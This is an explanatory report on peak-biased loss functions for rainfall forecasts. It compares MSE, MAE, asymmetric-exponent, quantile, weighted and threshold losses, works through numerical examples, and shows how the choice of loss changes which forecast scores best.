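# Peak-biased loss functions for judging rainfall forecasts, and why they can rank models differently from average error

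## What do the usual measures of rainfall forecast error count?

A peak-biased loss function is an error measure for rainfall forecasts that penalizes forecasting too little rain more than forecasting too much, or that gives extra weight to heavy falls. "Loss" and "score" both mean a number computed from a forecast and the rain that fell, and in this report a lower number is always better. Researchers use losses to train models, adjusting each one until its loss is as low as they can get it, and to judge finished forecasters, ranking them by average loss. For both jobs they usually take a plain average of the errors over all days. Replacing that average with a peak-biased loss can reverse the ranking of two forecasters.

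### Rainfall as data

Many days have no rain, most wet days bring a little, and a few bring a great deal. Hunt (2025), in *Stop using root-mean-square error as a precipitation target!*, describes this distribution of daily rainfall as having a lump of probability at exactly zero, no negative values, and a heavy upper tail.

Pendergrass and Knutti, in *The Uneven Nature of Daily Precipitation and Its Change*, used data from 185 weather stations between 1999 and 2014 and found that half of a year's precipitation at the median station falls in the wettest 12 days. Snider (2018), in *Half of the world's annual precipitation falls in just 12 days*, adds that a quarter of the total fell in six days and three quarters in 27, which leaves more than 330 days for the last quarter.

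Much of the later evidence comes from India, which officially classifies rain by its daily total. The Ministry of Earth Sciences (2023) defines light rain as 2.5 to 15.5 mm in a day, moderate rain as 15.6 to 64.4 mm, heavy rain as 64.5 to 115.5 mm, very heavy rain as 115.6 to 204.4 mm, and extremely heavy rain as anything above 204.4 mm.

### Bias, MAE and MSE

Suppose 0, 4, 0, 80 and 6 mm of rain fall on five successive days, and three forecasters had each given a figure for every day. The error on a day is the forecast minus the observed amount. Three averages of it are in common use:

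- bias = the average of the errors, with their signs;
- mean absolute error (MAE) = the average of their sizes, ignoring sign;
- mean squared error (MSE) = the average of their squares.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Bias (mm) | MAE (mm) | MSE (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0 | 4 | 0 | 80 | 6 | | | |
| Smooth forecast | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 20 | −2 | 18 | 596 |
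| Late forecast | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 80 | 0 | 29.6 | 2,190 |
| Dry forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −18 | 18 | 1,290 |

The smooth forecast has errors of +5, +6, +15, −50 and +14 mm. They sum to −10 mm over the five days, so the bias is −2 mm. *Mean Absolute Error (MAE)*, a page of definitions from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, calls a negative bias a dry bias. Bias does not measure how large the errors are. The late forecast is wrong by 74 mm on two of the five days, but its bias is zero because the two errors cancel.

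Strictly, "mean error" is another name for bias, and *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, uses it that way. Much of the writing on AI weather models uses "mean error" or "average error" loosely for overall accuracy as measured by MSE or MAE. This report uses the loose sense and calls the signed quantity bias. Many studies also report the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of MSE, which is back in millimetres (24.4 for the smooth forecast) and ranks forecasters in the same order as MSE.

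MSE does account for heavy rain, because squaring gives the heavy day more weight. Day 4 contributes 50 of the 90 mm of absolute error in the smooth forecast, or 56%, but 84% of its squared error. MAE, unlike MSE, gives the smooth forecast and a forecast of no rain the same score, 18. The smooth forecast scores clearly better on MSE even though it never exceeds 30 mm, which is moderate rain in India.

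### Hits, misses and false alarms

Someone deciding whether to clear a street before a flood needs to know whether warnings are right, and an average error in millimetres is little help with that. To check warnings, forecasters choose a threshold, such as 64.5 mm, and sort the days into four groups. A day is a hit if the forecast and the rain both reach the threshold, a miss if only the rain does, a false alarm if only the forecast does, and a correct negative if neither does.

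*Forecast verification* has an invented year of daily rain-or-no-rain forecasts with 82 hits, 23 misses, 38 false alarms and 222 correct negatives. From these come the ratios that most rainfall studies report:

- detection rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses) = 82 ÷ 105 = 0.78;
- false alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms) = 38 ÷ 120 = 0.32;
- frequency bias = (hits + false alarms) ÷ (hits + misses) = 120 ÷ 105 = 1.14.

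The false alarm *ratio* is the share of warnings that turned out wrong. The false alarm *rate* divides the same 38 false alarms by the 260 days without rain, which gives 0.15. When events are rare, there are so many uneventful days that the rate can be tiny even if most warnings are wrong.

Each of these numbers is easy to improve on its own. A forecaster who predicts a flood every day has a perfect detection rate, and one who never predicted rain in that invented year would have been correct on 71% of days. Frequency bias compares how often an event is forecast with how often it happens, without matching the dates. In the five-day example, the late forecast and the record each contain one heavy day, so the forecast has the ideal frequency bias of 1 despite having no hits. The smooth and dry forecasts get the same counts at this threshold, with one miss each and no false alarms, although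 the smooth forecast's MSE is less than half the dry one's.

### The double penalty

The late forecast is good in most respects, since it predicts a storm of the right size and is off by a day. Its MSE is still 70% higher than that of the dry forecast, which predicts no storm, because MSE counts the timing error twice. The late forecast is 74 mm too low on the day the storm came and 74 mm too high on the day it predicted the storm. Meteorologists call this the double penalty.

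The same happens in space. Goeber and Wilson, in *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?*, imagine two neighbouring areas, with one unit of rain in the first and none in the second. A forecast that puts the whole unit in the wrong area has an RMSE of 1. Forecasting no rain in either area gives 0.71, and forecasting half a unit in both gives 0.5. The last two forecasts have the same absolute error, half that of the first.

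Haiden and Lledó (2023), in *Verifying high-resolution forecasts*, make the same comparison for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and regard the misplaced storm as the more valuable forecast, at least when the displacement is small. That seems right, since anyone issuing a warning would also look at the neighbouring points. But the penalty for misplacing the storm also shrinks as the displacement does. In Goeber and Wilson's example, if the forecast and observed storms overlap over a fraction *f* of their width, the sharp forecast has an RMSE of √(1 − *f*), which is lower than that of the half-unit forecast once the overlap exceeds three quarters.

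Thresholds do not remove the problem. Goeber and Wilson also give an example with nine grid boxes and heavy rain in one of them. A forecast that places the rain in the box next door has one miss and one false alarm at thresholds of both 1 mm and 4 mm. A forecast that spreads the same total over four boxes, including the right one, has one hit and three false alarms at 1 mm. At 4 mm it has only one miss, because none of its boxes reaches that threshold.

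### Why training on MSE flattens the peaks

The forecasts in these comparisons come from very different methods. Physics-based models, also known as numerical weather prediction, solve equations of the atmosphere forward from its current state. ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, HRES, is an example. AI models learn from past records how the weather, or the rain alone, tends to develop. Persistence is the forecast that tomorrow's rain will equal today's, and climatology is the long-term average for the place and time of year. Both serve mainly as baselines that a serious forecast should beat.

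A physics-based model produces a single possible realisation of the coming weather, according to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and does not minimise any particular loss. The double penalty therefore affects only the model's score, whereas it also shapes the forecasts of an AI model that minimises MSE.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show this in a few lines. Measure the observed quantity as a departure from its average, in units such that its standard deviation is 1. Let the forecast departures have standard deviation *s* and correlation *r* with what happens. The expected squared error is then

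*s*² + 1 − 2*sr*,

and for a given *r* it is smallest when *s* = *r*. Unless the forecast is perfect, *r* is below 1, so the best forecast by MSE varies less than the weather does. With a correlation of 0.6, a forecast with realistic ups and downs (*s* = 1) has an expected error of 0.8, and shrinking every departure to 60% of its size lowers this to 0.64. Below a correlation of 0.5 the realistic forecast does worse than one that never departs from the average at all. Subich and colleagues write the argument for bell-shaped variables, which rainfall certainly is not, but the algebra needs only the variances and the correlation.

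A given displacement adds more error for small features because it is a larger part of their width. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) treats a weather feature as a wave and finds that a 50-kilometre displacement adds about 1,600 times as much error for a convective system, the scale of thunderstorm clusters, as for a wave that spans a continent. That figure uses an approximation for small shifts; the full formula gives closer to 1,300. By the full formula, shifting a wave by more than a sixth of its length adds more error than leaving it out. For rain bands 200 kilometres apart, that threshold is about 33 kilometres.

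GraphCast, a full-scale AI weather model from Google DeepMind, shows the effect. Its grid points are roughly 28 kilometres apart, but Subich and colleagues found that its five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the natural variability at wavelengths of about 1,250 kilometres, and more at shorter ones. They then continued the training with a loss that separates errors of strength from errors of position, and put the new limit at about 160 kilometres. This figure is not quite comparable with the first, because it marks the wavelength at which the retrained model begins to show too much variability. In five-day forecasts of Hurricane Ian, both versions placed the storm within about 125 kilometres of its true position, but the MSE-trained version made it unrealistically weak.

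Cao, Li and colleagues write in *Enhancing Machine Learning Models for Nowcasting and Short-Term Forecasting of Precipitation* that models trained on MSE usually predict too little heavy rain and too much light rain. Hunt tested the effect of the loss by training the same network twice to turn coarse rainfall maps of the Beijing area into finer ones, an easier task than forecasting. The network detected about 50% of the rain above the 99th percentile when trained on RMSE, and about 60% when trained on a loss designed for data with many zeros and a long tail.

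It is harder to say how much of the missing heavy rain in real forecasts comes from the loss. Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues (2026), in *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model*, compared how often forecasts and satellite estimates exceeded 100 mm in a day. The MSE-trained version of ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, did so 4% as often as the satellite record, but ECMWF's physics-based model, which was not trained on MSE, reached only 17%. These figures are frequency biases, so they don't show whether the heavy rain was forecast in the right places. The training data also contribute to the shortfall, because AIFS was trained on rainfall from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that has too few heavy falls. When Schmitt and colleagues replaced only the rainfall data for a newer AIFS version with satellite estimates, keeping the same network and loss, the share of events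 above 50 mm rose from about 30% to 68%. The forecasts were also judged against satellite estimates, which must have helped.

That newer version no longer trains on MSE, and neither does Google's latest model, described in *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026). Both minimise the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole distribution of forecast amounts with the amount observed. WeatherNext 3 issues 64 alternative forecasts at a time. The argument for smoothing does not apply to the individual forecasts, but it does apply when they are averaged into a single map. Cao and colleagues note that such averages have lower errors than a single run and often flatten the extremes.

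A model can therefore have the lowest MSE and still miss the floods, as the smooth five-day forecast does. Schmitt and colleagues complain that "improvements in mean error rarely translate to actionable forecasts of severe flooding". Narula, Jain and colleagues had run into the same problem while training neural networks on a century of Indian rainfall data for *Comparing skill of historical rainfall data based monsoon rainfall prediction in India* (2024). They called MSE the default choice, considered it worse to forecast too little rain than too much, and gave the two errors different exponents in a loss they named "peak-biased".

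## How is a peak-biased loss built?

In MAE and MSE, an error of 10 mm counts the same whether the forecast was too high or too low, and whether the day was wet or dry. In a peak-biased loss, the penalty also depends on the direction of the error, on how wet the day was, or on both. In the formulas below, *y* is the rain that fell, *x* is the forecast, and *e* is the size of the error, |*x* − *y*|.

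### Unequal exponents

Narula and colleagues made the direction of the error count. In their loss, the Indian peak-biased loss from here on, a single forecast costs

- *e*¹·⁵ if it was too low;
- *e* if it was too high.

A forecaster's loss is the average of these costs. In *Deep learning for short-range monsoon rainfall forecast using ground truth rainfall data*, a later paper by much the same group, Jain, Batra and colleagues call the exponents α and β, require α to be larger than β, and again set them to 1.5 and 1.

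| Size of error (mm) | Cost of an over-forecast | Cost of an under-forecast | Squared error, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 25 | 25 | 125 | 625 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

For an error of *e* mm, the loss weights an under-forecast √*e* times as heavily as an over-forecast. One under-forecast by 4 mm counts as much as two over-forecasts by 4 mm, and one by 100 mm counts as much as ten over-forecasts by 100 mm.

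Despite its name, the peak-biased Indian loss gives large under-forecasts less weight, relative to small ones, than MSE does. It penalises under-forecasting by 100 mm 8 times as much as under-forecasting by 25 mm, whereas MSE penalises it 16 times as much. If every error were an under-forecast, MSE would emphasise peaks more. The Indian loss's bias towards peaks comes from its lighter penalty for over-forecasts, which for a 100 mm error is a tenth of the penalty for an under-forecast of the same size.

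The same holds in training, which depends on how much the loss changes when the forecast moves by a millimetre. If a forecast is 100 mm too low, raising it by 1 mm reduces the Indian loss by about 15 and the squared error by about 200. If it is 100 mm too high, lowering it by 1 mm reduces the Indian loss by 1 and the squared error by about 200. For errors of the same size, training on MSE therefore corrects low and high forecasts equally strongly, whereas the Indian loss corrects low forecasts 15 times as strongly as high ones.

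Penalizing over-forecasts lightly also removes most of the double penalty. If a forecaster predicts an 80 mm storm for the wrong day, the missed storm adds 80¹·⁵, or about 716, to the loss, and the false alarm adds 80. Predicting no storm at all would add only the 716, so the mistimed forecast's loss is 11% higher, compared with 100% higher under MSE.

For errors smaller than 1 mm, the loss penalizes over-forecasts more than under-forecasts. An under-forecast by 0.25 mm adds 0.125 to the loss, half as much as an over-forecast of the same size. Jain and colleagues write that α > β ensures a heavier penalty for underestimation, but this is true only of errors above 1 mm. The exception matters little for floods, since India does not count a day's total below 2.5 mm as light rain.

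Under-forecasts and over-forecasts always cost the same at an error of one unit, so the loss depends on the unit used for rain. With rain in centimetres, the costs would be equal at 10 mm, and the ratio of under-forecast to over-forecast cost for 100 mm errors would fall from 10 to about 3.2. With rain in inches, the costs would be equal at 25.4 mm. Jain and colleagues give the loss in the mixed unit "mm1.5 + mm", which is a sign of this dependence. The cost of an under-forecast can be written as *e* × √(*e* / 1 mm), where the 1 mm is a setting like any other, even though the choice of unit determined it. The period over which rain accumulates has a similar effect. Narula and colleagues also apply the loss to three-day totals. If the errors triple, the cost of under-forecasts rises 5.2-fold and that of over-forecasts only threefold, so the same two exponents penalise under-forecasts relatively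 more over three days than over one.

Narula and colleagues found the exponent 1.5 by trial. Higher values made their networks overshoot the peaks substantially, and lower values made them follow heavy rain poorly. This is plausible, because with an exponent of 2, one under-forecast by 100 mm would weigh as much as a hundred over-forecasts of that size, and with 1.25 only as much as three. Jain and colleagues chose the pair that did best on standard measures of rainfall forecasts. They justify penalizing under-forecasts more heavily on the grounds that underestimating extreme rain harms people more. The 1.5 was tuned rather than derived from that harm, so it is not an estimate of how much worse a missed flood is than a false alarm.

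### Unequal slopes

Statisticians have an older way to make direction count, which is to keep the exponent and change the slope. The pinball loss, or quantile loss, has one parameter τ between 0 and 1, and a forecast costs

- τ*e* if it was too low;
- (1 − τ)*e* if it was too high.

With τ = 0.9, an under-forecast by 10 mm gives a loss of 9 and an over-forecast by 10 mm gives a loss of 1. This 9 to 1 ratio holds for errors of any size. With τ = 0.5, the two slopes are equal and the loss is half the absolute error. For any τ, the expected loss is lowest when the forecast is the τ-quantile, and Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, notes that the literature generally recommends this loss for judging quantile forecasts.

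The expectile loss is the squared counterpart, with a penalty of τ*e*² for under-forecasts and (1 − τ)*e*² for over-forecasts. At τ = 0.5, this is half the squared error. At τ = 0.9, the penalty for a 10 mm error is 90 if the forecast is too low and 10 if it is too high. Like MSE, the expectile loss puts heavy weight on the largest under-forecasts, which the Indian loss does not. Over-forecasts get a smaller penalty at τ = 0.9, but it still grows with the square of the error. An over-forecast by 100 mm has a penalty of 1,000, about the same as an under-forecast by 33 mm.

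The Indian loss behaves like a pinball loss whose τ rises with the error. Matching its ratio of undershoot to overshoot penalties requires τ = 0.67 for errors of 4 mm, 0.83 for 25 mm and 0.91 for 100 mm. So, relative to an undershoot of the same size, it penalizes a large overshoot less than a small one. It is not obvious that anyone would want this, because a false alarm for 100 mm may close schools and force a valley to evacuate, unlike one for 4 mm.

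With the pinball and expectile losses, the ranking of forecasters also doesn't depend on the units. Gneiting calls a score homogeneous of order *b* if multiplying both the forecast and the observation by a factor *c* multiplies the score by |*c*|ᵇ. The pinball loss is homogeneous of order 1 and the expectile loss of order 2, so changing from millimetres to inches multiplies every forecaster's score by the same factor. The Indian loss is not homogeneous, because its two halves scale differently.

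A single network can use several values of τ at once. *Beyond MSE* (2026) does this for nowcasting, the forecasting of rain over the next few hours, usually from radar maps. Its network produces a map for each of several quantiles, each trained with its own pinball loss, and the median map serves as the single forecast. The loss for the median map is symmetric, though training on the other quantiles may also affect that map. A forecast trained to penalize underprediction more heavily would have to come from one of the higher-quantile maps.

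### Weights that grow with the observed rain

A peak-biased loss multiplies an ordinary error by a weight that depends on how much rain fell. Gneiting gives the general form, *w*(*y*) times any score, and one of his examples is the squared error multiplied by the observation itself, *y*(*x* − *y*)². With this loss, an error of 10 mm scores 4,000 when 40 mm fell and 400 when 4 mm fell. On a dry day every forecast scores zero, even one of 100 mm, so a weight for rainfall needs a minimum above zero.

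Shi, Gao and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Precipitation Nowcasting*, used such a floor in two early losses of this kind for neural networks. They used radar maps of the area around Hong Kong, taken every six minutes on rainy days from 2009 to 2015, and weighted each pixel according to its observed rain rate. Balanced MSE is the sum of the weighted squared errors, and balanced MAE is the sum of the weighted absolute errors. They trained their networks on the sum of the two. The last column below is calculated from their weights and frequencies.

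| Observed rate (mm per hour) | Share of the data (%) | Weight | Share of the total weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2 | 94.63 | 1 | 72.6 |
| 2 to 5 | 2.46 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 5 to 10 | 1.35 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 10 to 30 | 1.14 | 10 | 8.7 |
| 30 and above | 0.42 | 30 | 9.7 |

Rates of 30 mm per hour and above, the level of a rainstorm warning, make up less than half a percent of the data but get almost a tenth of the weight. The classes are still far from balanced, because rates below 2 mm per hour are about 225 times as common as the heaviest class and keep nearly three quarters of the weight. However, the heaviest class will usually have a larger share of the loss than of the weight, because its errors are larger.

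For a given true rain rate, the balanced losses are symmetric. If the true rate was 40 mm per hour, forecasts of 30 and 50 both give a balanced MSE of 30 × 100 = 3,000. But the balanced losses still strongly favour forecasts of heavy rain, because the weight depends on the true rate. Missing a storm of 40 mm per hour altogether gives a loss of 30 × 1,600 = 48,000. Forecasting the same storm where no rain fell gives a loss of 1,600, as under ordinary MSE, because a dry pixel has a weight of 1. The loss for the missed storm is 30 times as large, even though the formula has no term for the direction of the error. Forecasting the storm in the wrong place is therefore only 3% worse than forecasting no storm. Balanced MSE thus has a more extreme effect on the double penalty than the Indian loss does, although its formula looks more even-handed.

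The steps in the weight are a lesser awkwardness. An error of 10 mm per hour costs 1,000 if the true rate was 29.9 and 3,000 if it was 30. Vicens-Miquel, McGovern and colleagues (2025), in *A Diffusion-Based Framework for High-Resolution Precipitation Forecasting over CONUS*, avoid such jumps in a model that forecasts hourly rain over the contiguous United States. They build the weight from sigmoids, S-shaped curves that climb smoothly from 0 to 1. With *s*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where e is the base of natural logarithms, it is

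*w*(*y*) = 3.5 *s*(150(*y* − 0.015)) + 5 *s*(50(*y* − 0.08)) + 6 *s*(20(*y* − 0.25)) + 7 *s*(10(*y* − 0.5)) + 0.6 [1 − *s*(150(*y* − 0.015))].

Each of the first four terms adds a smooth step to the weight, centred on *y* = 0.015, 0.08, 0.25 and 0.5. The last term sets a minimum weight for dry pixels, which make up about three quarters of their data, and fades out as soon as there is rain. The equation gives no unit for *y*, which they describe as rainfall intensity. The weight is about 1.05 at *y* = 0, 6.3 at 0.08, 12 at 0.25 and 18 at 0.5, and it levels off at 21.5. This range is similar to that of the Hong Kong weights.

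Vicens-Miquel and colleagues multiply this weight by the absolute error and give the result a factor of only 0.2 in their full loss. The remaining 0.8 goes to an absolute error without a rainfall weight, divided by the amount of noise in the input. Their diffusion model learns to recover a clean map from a noisy one, and the division makes errors count for more when there was little noise to remove. They chose the factor by tuning, as they did the positions and heights of the steps. According to *Beyond MSE*, when weights of this kind improve forecasts of heavy rain, they often make forecasts worse elsewhere.

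### Weights by local rarity

A fixed scale of weights treats 30 mm as the same event everywhere. That is a poor fit for a region such as West Africa, where Sagna, Lguensat and Diatta (2026), in *Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG over West Africa*, trained networks to turn coarse weather maps into detailed maps of daily rain. From June to October the average exceeds 15 mm a day on the coast of Guinea and is below 1 mm in the Sahara. They use a loss that Doury and colleagues proposed in 2024, in which a forecast costs

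|*y* − *x*| + *G*(*y*)² × max(0, *y* − *x*).

The first term is the ordinary absolute error. The second adds a penalty only for under-forecasts, and its size depends on how unusual the rain was for the place. *G*(*y*) is the fraction of local wet days with less rain than *y*, estimated from a gamma distribution, a standard curve with a long upper tail that is used for positive amounts.

Sagna and colleagues fit the curve at each grid point using all training days with at least 1 mm of rain. They compute its shape from the gap between the logarithm of the average amount and the average of the logarithms, which is wide when a few large falls dominate. They then set the scale so that the curve has the observed average. Grid points with fewer than 20 wet days share a single curve. Doury and colleagues' fit differs in its details.

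An under-forecast by *e* thus gives a loss of *e*(1 + *G*²). Suppose wet-day rainfall follows the simplest gamma curve, the exponential, and averages 20 mm in one town and 8 mm in another. If 10 mm falls and the forecast was zero, the loss is 11.5 in the wetter town and 15.1 in the drier one. If 40 mm falls and the forecast was 30 mm, the losses are 17.5 and 19.9. An over-forecast by 10 mm gives a loss of 10 in both towns. Squaring *G* keeps the extra penalty small for ordinary rain, with only 25% added on the median wet day, where *G* is 0.5.

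Because *G* cannot exceed 1, an under-forecast is never penalized more than twice as heavily as an over-forecast of the same size. A pinball loss with τ = 2/3 applies a ratio of 2 every day, whereas this loss only approaches it for the rarest falls. The asymmetry is mild compared with that of the Indian loss, which already reaches a ratio of 2 at an error of 4 mm. In return, the weighting does not depend on the unit of rainfall, since *G* is a fraction, and no single cloudburst can count for more than twice its plain error in the average.

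### Asymmetry above a threshold

Exloss combines direction and size more abruptly. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed it in *ExtremeCast* for a global model of wind, temperature, humidity and pressure. The model does not predict rain, but the same loss could be used for it. Exloss is a squared error with an extra penalty when the true value is above the 90th percentile and the forecast is too low, or when the true value is below the 10th percentile and the forecast is too high. The 10th percentile of daily rain is usually zero, and where it is, the second penalty would never apply.

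The size of the extra penalty for under-forecasts comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest value in a big sample. These maxima follow a lopsided distribution, and the corresponding loss curve penalizes under-forecasts less than over-forecasts. Xu and colleagues stretch the errors on the low side until the areas under the two sides of the curve match, within a margin of a tenth of the distribution's scale. The resulting stretch of 10/9 multiplies the squared error by 100/81, an increase of about 23%.

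The number is less certain than the derivation makes it seem. Solving their equation for that margin gives a stretch of only about 1.017 and a surcharge of 3%, but their final formula multiplies the error by 100/81 before squaring it, which gives a surcharge of 52%. All three values are small compared with the factors above, and it seems best to treat the surcharge as another tuned setting.

*RainBalance* (2026), a study of nowcasting from satellite navigation signals, compares its method with a related but harsher loss, the Extreme Penalized Loss. This loss uses ordinary MSE for normal values and an asymmetric penalty that grows exponentially for values above a threshold. A penalty that doubled with every 10 mm would be 1,024 times as large at 100 mm as at zero. Xu and colleagues warn that a loss of this type can grow out of control in practice.

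### Direction, size or both

Whether a loss is symmetric in direction also depends on which errors count as equal. So far, an over-forecast and an under-forecast have counted as equal when they miss by the same number of millimetres. *Optimal prediction of positive-valued spatial processes* (2024) argues that for quantities that cannot be negative, it is more natural to pair errors by factor, such as forecasting half of what fell and forecasting double. By that standard, MSE and MAE are already asymmetric because they penalise forecasting double more than forecasting half, which puts forecasts of heavy rain at a disadvantage. If 40 mm fell, a forecast of 20 mm has a squared error of 400 and a forecast of 80 mm has a squared error of 1,600.

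Some peak-biased losses do not always penalise forecasting half the actual rain more than forecasting double. The Indian loss does so only when more than 8 mm fell. The loss with local rarity weights never does, because it penalises under-forecasts at most twice as much per millimetre, and the doubled forecast is off by twice as many millimetres. For floods, which depend on the amount of water, measuring errors in millimetres seems better than measuring them as ratios. But a network whose errors grow in proportion to the rain may still tend to forecast too little rain under a loss that looks biased towards peaks.

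The table gives the penalty for the same 10 mm error in four situations. It also gives the penalty for forecasting half the observed rainfall divided by the penalty for forecasting double, when 40 mm fell. The assumptions are τ = 0.9 for the pinball and expectile losses, an exponential curve with an average wet day of 20 mm for the local rarity weights, and a 90th percentile between 20 and 40 mm with the 100/81 extra penalty for Exloss. For balanced MSE, the rainfall amounts are hourly rates. The sigmoid weighting belongs with balanced MSE, and the Extreme Penalized Loss with Exloss.

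| Loss | 40 mm fell, forecast 30 | 40 mm fell, forecast 50 | 20 mm fell, forecast 10 | 20 mm fell, forecast 30 | Halving ÷ doubling | Asymmetric in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | neither |
| MSE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.25 | neither |
| Indian peak-biased loss | 31.6 | 10 | 31.6 | 10 | 2.24 | direction of error |
| Pinball loss | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.50 | direction of error |
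| Expectile loss | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 2.25 | direction of error |
| Squared error times observed rain | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.25 | size of event |
| Balanced MSE | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.25 | size of event |
| Absolute error with local rarity weights | 17.5 | 10 | 14.0 | 10 | 0.87 | both |
| Exloss | 123 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.31 | both |

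## Which forecast does a peak-biased loss reward?

Suppose a forecaster knows the probability of every possible amount of rain tomorrow but may publish only one figure. A figure's expected loss is its average loss over all those amounts, weighted by their probabilities. The optimal forecast is the figure with the lowest expected loss. It depends on the loss function as well as the probabilities, so two forecasters who agree on the probabilities can both be right to publish different figures if different loss functions are used to judge them.

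### Means, medians and quantiles

The optimum is the point where raising the forecast slightly stops reducing the expected loss. Under MAE, an extra millimetre adds 1 mm to the error if less rain falls than forecast and subtracts 1 mm if more falls. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the expected error until the two outcomes are equally likely, which happens at the median. The pinball loss rewards the τ-quantile by the same reasoning, because an extra millimetre adds 1 − τ to the loss if less rain falls and subtracts τ if more does.

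Under MSE, the reduction in loss from moving a forecast slightly closer to the observed value also grows with the size of the error, and the forecast that minimizes expected loss is the mean. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2025) gives a short proof that the expected squared error of any forecast exceeds that of the mean by the squared distance between the two.

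A loss is consistent for a quantity, such as the mean, if a forecaster who truthfully reports that quantity can expect the lowest loss. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price to show what happens when the loss and the quantity do not match. One forecaster, the "statistician", had full knowledge of the process and reported the true mean every day. A "pessimist" reported 0.05 every day. The statistician had a much lower MSE than the pessimist (5.07 against 7.61) but a slightly higher MAE (0.97 against 0.96). In that simulation the median is less than half the mean, so the pessimist's constant was often closer to what happened. A third forecaster, with the statistician's knowledge, reported the median and got an MAE of 0.86.

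Gneiting concludes that anyone comparing forecasts has to tell the forecasters in advance either which loss they will be judged by or which quantity to report. Daily rainfall is also heavily skewed, so the same advice applies.

### The condition for the Indian loss

Let *Y* be tomorrow's rain and *x* the forecast, both in millimetres. Raising *x* by a tiny amount costs that amount whenever less rain than *x* falls. Whenever more falls, it saves 1.5√(*Y* − *x*) times that amount, because that is the slope of the under-forecast penalty. At the optimum the expected cost and the expected saving are equal:

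P(*Y* < *x*) = 1.5 × E[√max(0, *Y* − *x*)].

In words, the probability of less rain than *x* equals 1.5 times the expected square root of the shortfall, which is the amount of rain above *x*, or zero if the rain doesn't exceed *x*. As *x* rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so they cross only once. If some exact amounts have a nonzero probability, as zero does for rain, the left side can jump past the right side without equalling it. The optimum is then the amount at which it jumps past.

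In *Generalized quantiles as risk measures*, Bellini, Klar and colleagues (2014) prove a general version for any pair of convex penalties, jumps included, and call the resulting optima generalized quantiles. The Indian loss is therefore consistent for a generalized quantile, and by Gneiting's standard it is legitimate, provided the forecasters know about it beforehand. But the published number is hard to explain to a farmer, whereas "the amount that rain will stay below nine times in ten" is easy to understand.

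### One day, three optimal forecasts

Suppose tomorrow has a 0.6 probability of no rain, a 0.3 probability of 10 mm, and a 0.1 probability of 60 mm. The median rainfall is 0 mm, and the mean is 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 9 mm.

For the Indian loss, try a forecast between 10 and 60 mm. The probability of less rain is then 0.9, and only the 60 mm outcome leaves a shortfall. The condition becomes

0.9 = 1.5 × 0.1 × √(60 − *x*),

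so the square root is 6, the shortfall is 36 mm, and the optimal forecast is 24 mm. Its expected loss is 0.6 × 24 + 0.3 × 14 + 0.1 × 36¹·⁵ = 14.4 + 4.2 + 21.6 = 40.2. The same calculation for the other forecasts and losses gives this table, with the lowest value in each row in bold.

| Expected loss | Forecast 0 mm | Forecast 9 mm | Forecast 24 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | **9** | 10.8 | 22.2 |
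| MSE | 390 | **309** | 534 |
| Indian peak-biased loss | 56.0 | 42.1 | **40.2** |

Each of the three forecasts scores best under one of the loss functions, although all three come from the same knowledge of the weather. The 24 mm forecast is too high nine times in ten, with a bias of +15 mm. Someone who read it as the amount of rain to expect would be badly misled.

Under the Indian loss, the mean is only 5% worse than the optimum, whereas under MSE the 24 mm forecast is 73% worse than the mean. On a day like this one, the Indian loss mainly penalises the dry forecast and scores 9 and 24 mm almost equally.

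The example also fits Narula and colleagues' finding that exponents above 1.5 made their networks overshoot the peaks. Raising the exponent for under-forecasts from 1.25 to 2 moves the optimal forecast from 9.7 mm, barely above the mean, to 55.5 mm, almost the full storm.

The tolerated shortfall of 36 mm does not depend on the size of the storm. If the rare outcome were 200 mm instead of 60, the optimal forecast would be 164 mm, well inside India's "very heavy" class, on the strength of a one-in-ten chance. The mean would be 23 mm. What the shortfall does depend on, very strongly, is the probability *p* of the storm. As long as the optimum lies above all the other possible amounts, the shortfall in millimetres is

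((1 − *p*) / 1.5*p*)²,

which is 7 mm at a probability of 20%, 36 mm at 10% and 160 mm at 5%. If the chance of the 200 mm storm fell from 10% to 5%, the optimal forecast would drop from 164 to 40 mm. A forecaster judged by this loss therefore needs good estimates of small probabilities, which are the hardest ones to check against past records.

### The same day in centimetres

The Indian loss depends on the unit of rain, so its optimal forecast does too. In centimetres the three outcomes are 0, 1 and 6. A forecast above 1 cm cannot satisfy the condition, since √(6 − *x*) would again have to be 6. Below 1 cm, both wet outcomes leave a shortfall, and the condition is

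0.6 = 1.5 × (0.3√(1 − *x*) + 0.1√(6 − *x*)).

The solution is about 0.68 cm (6.8 mm), which is less than the mean. With rainfall measured in inches, even a tiny nonzero forecast adds more loss than it removes, so the optimum is zero.

| Unit of rain | Optimal forecast | Loss of 0 mm | Loss of 9 mm | Loss of 24 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millimetres | 24 mm | 56.0 | 42.1 | **40.2** |
| Centimetres | 6.8 mm | 1.77 | **1.70** | 2.54 |
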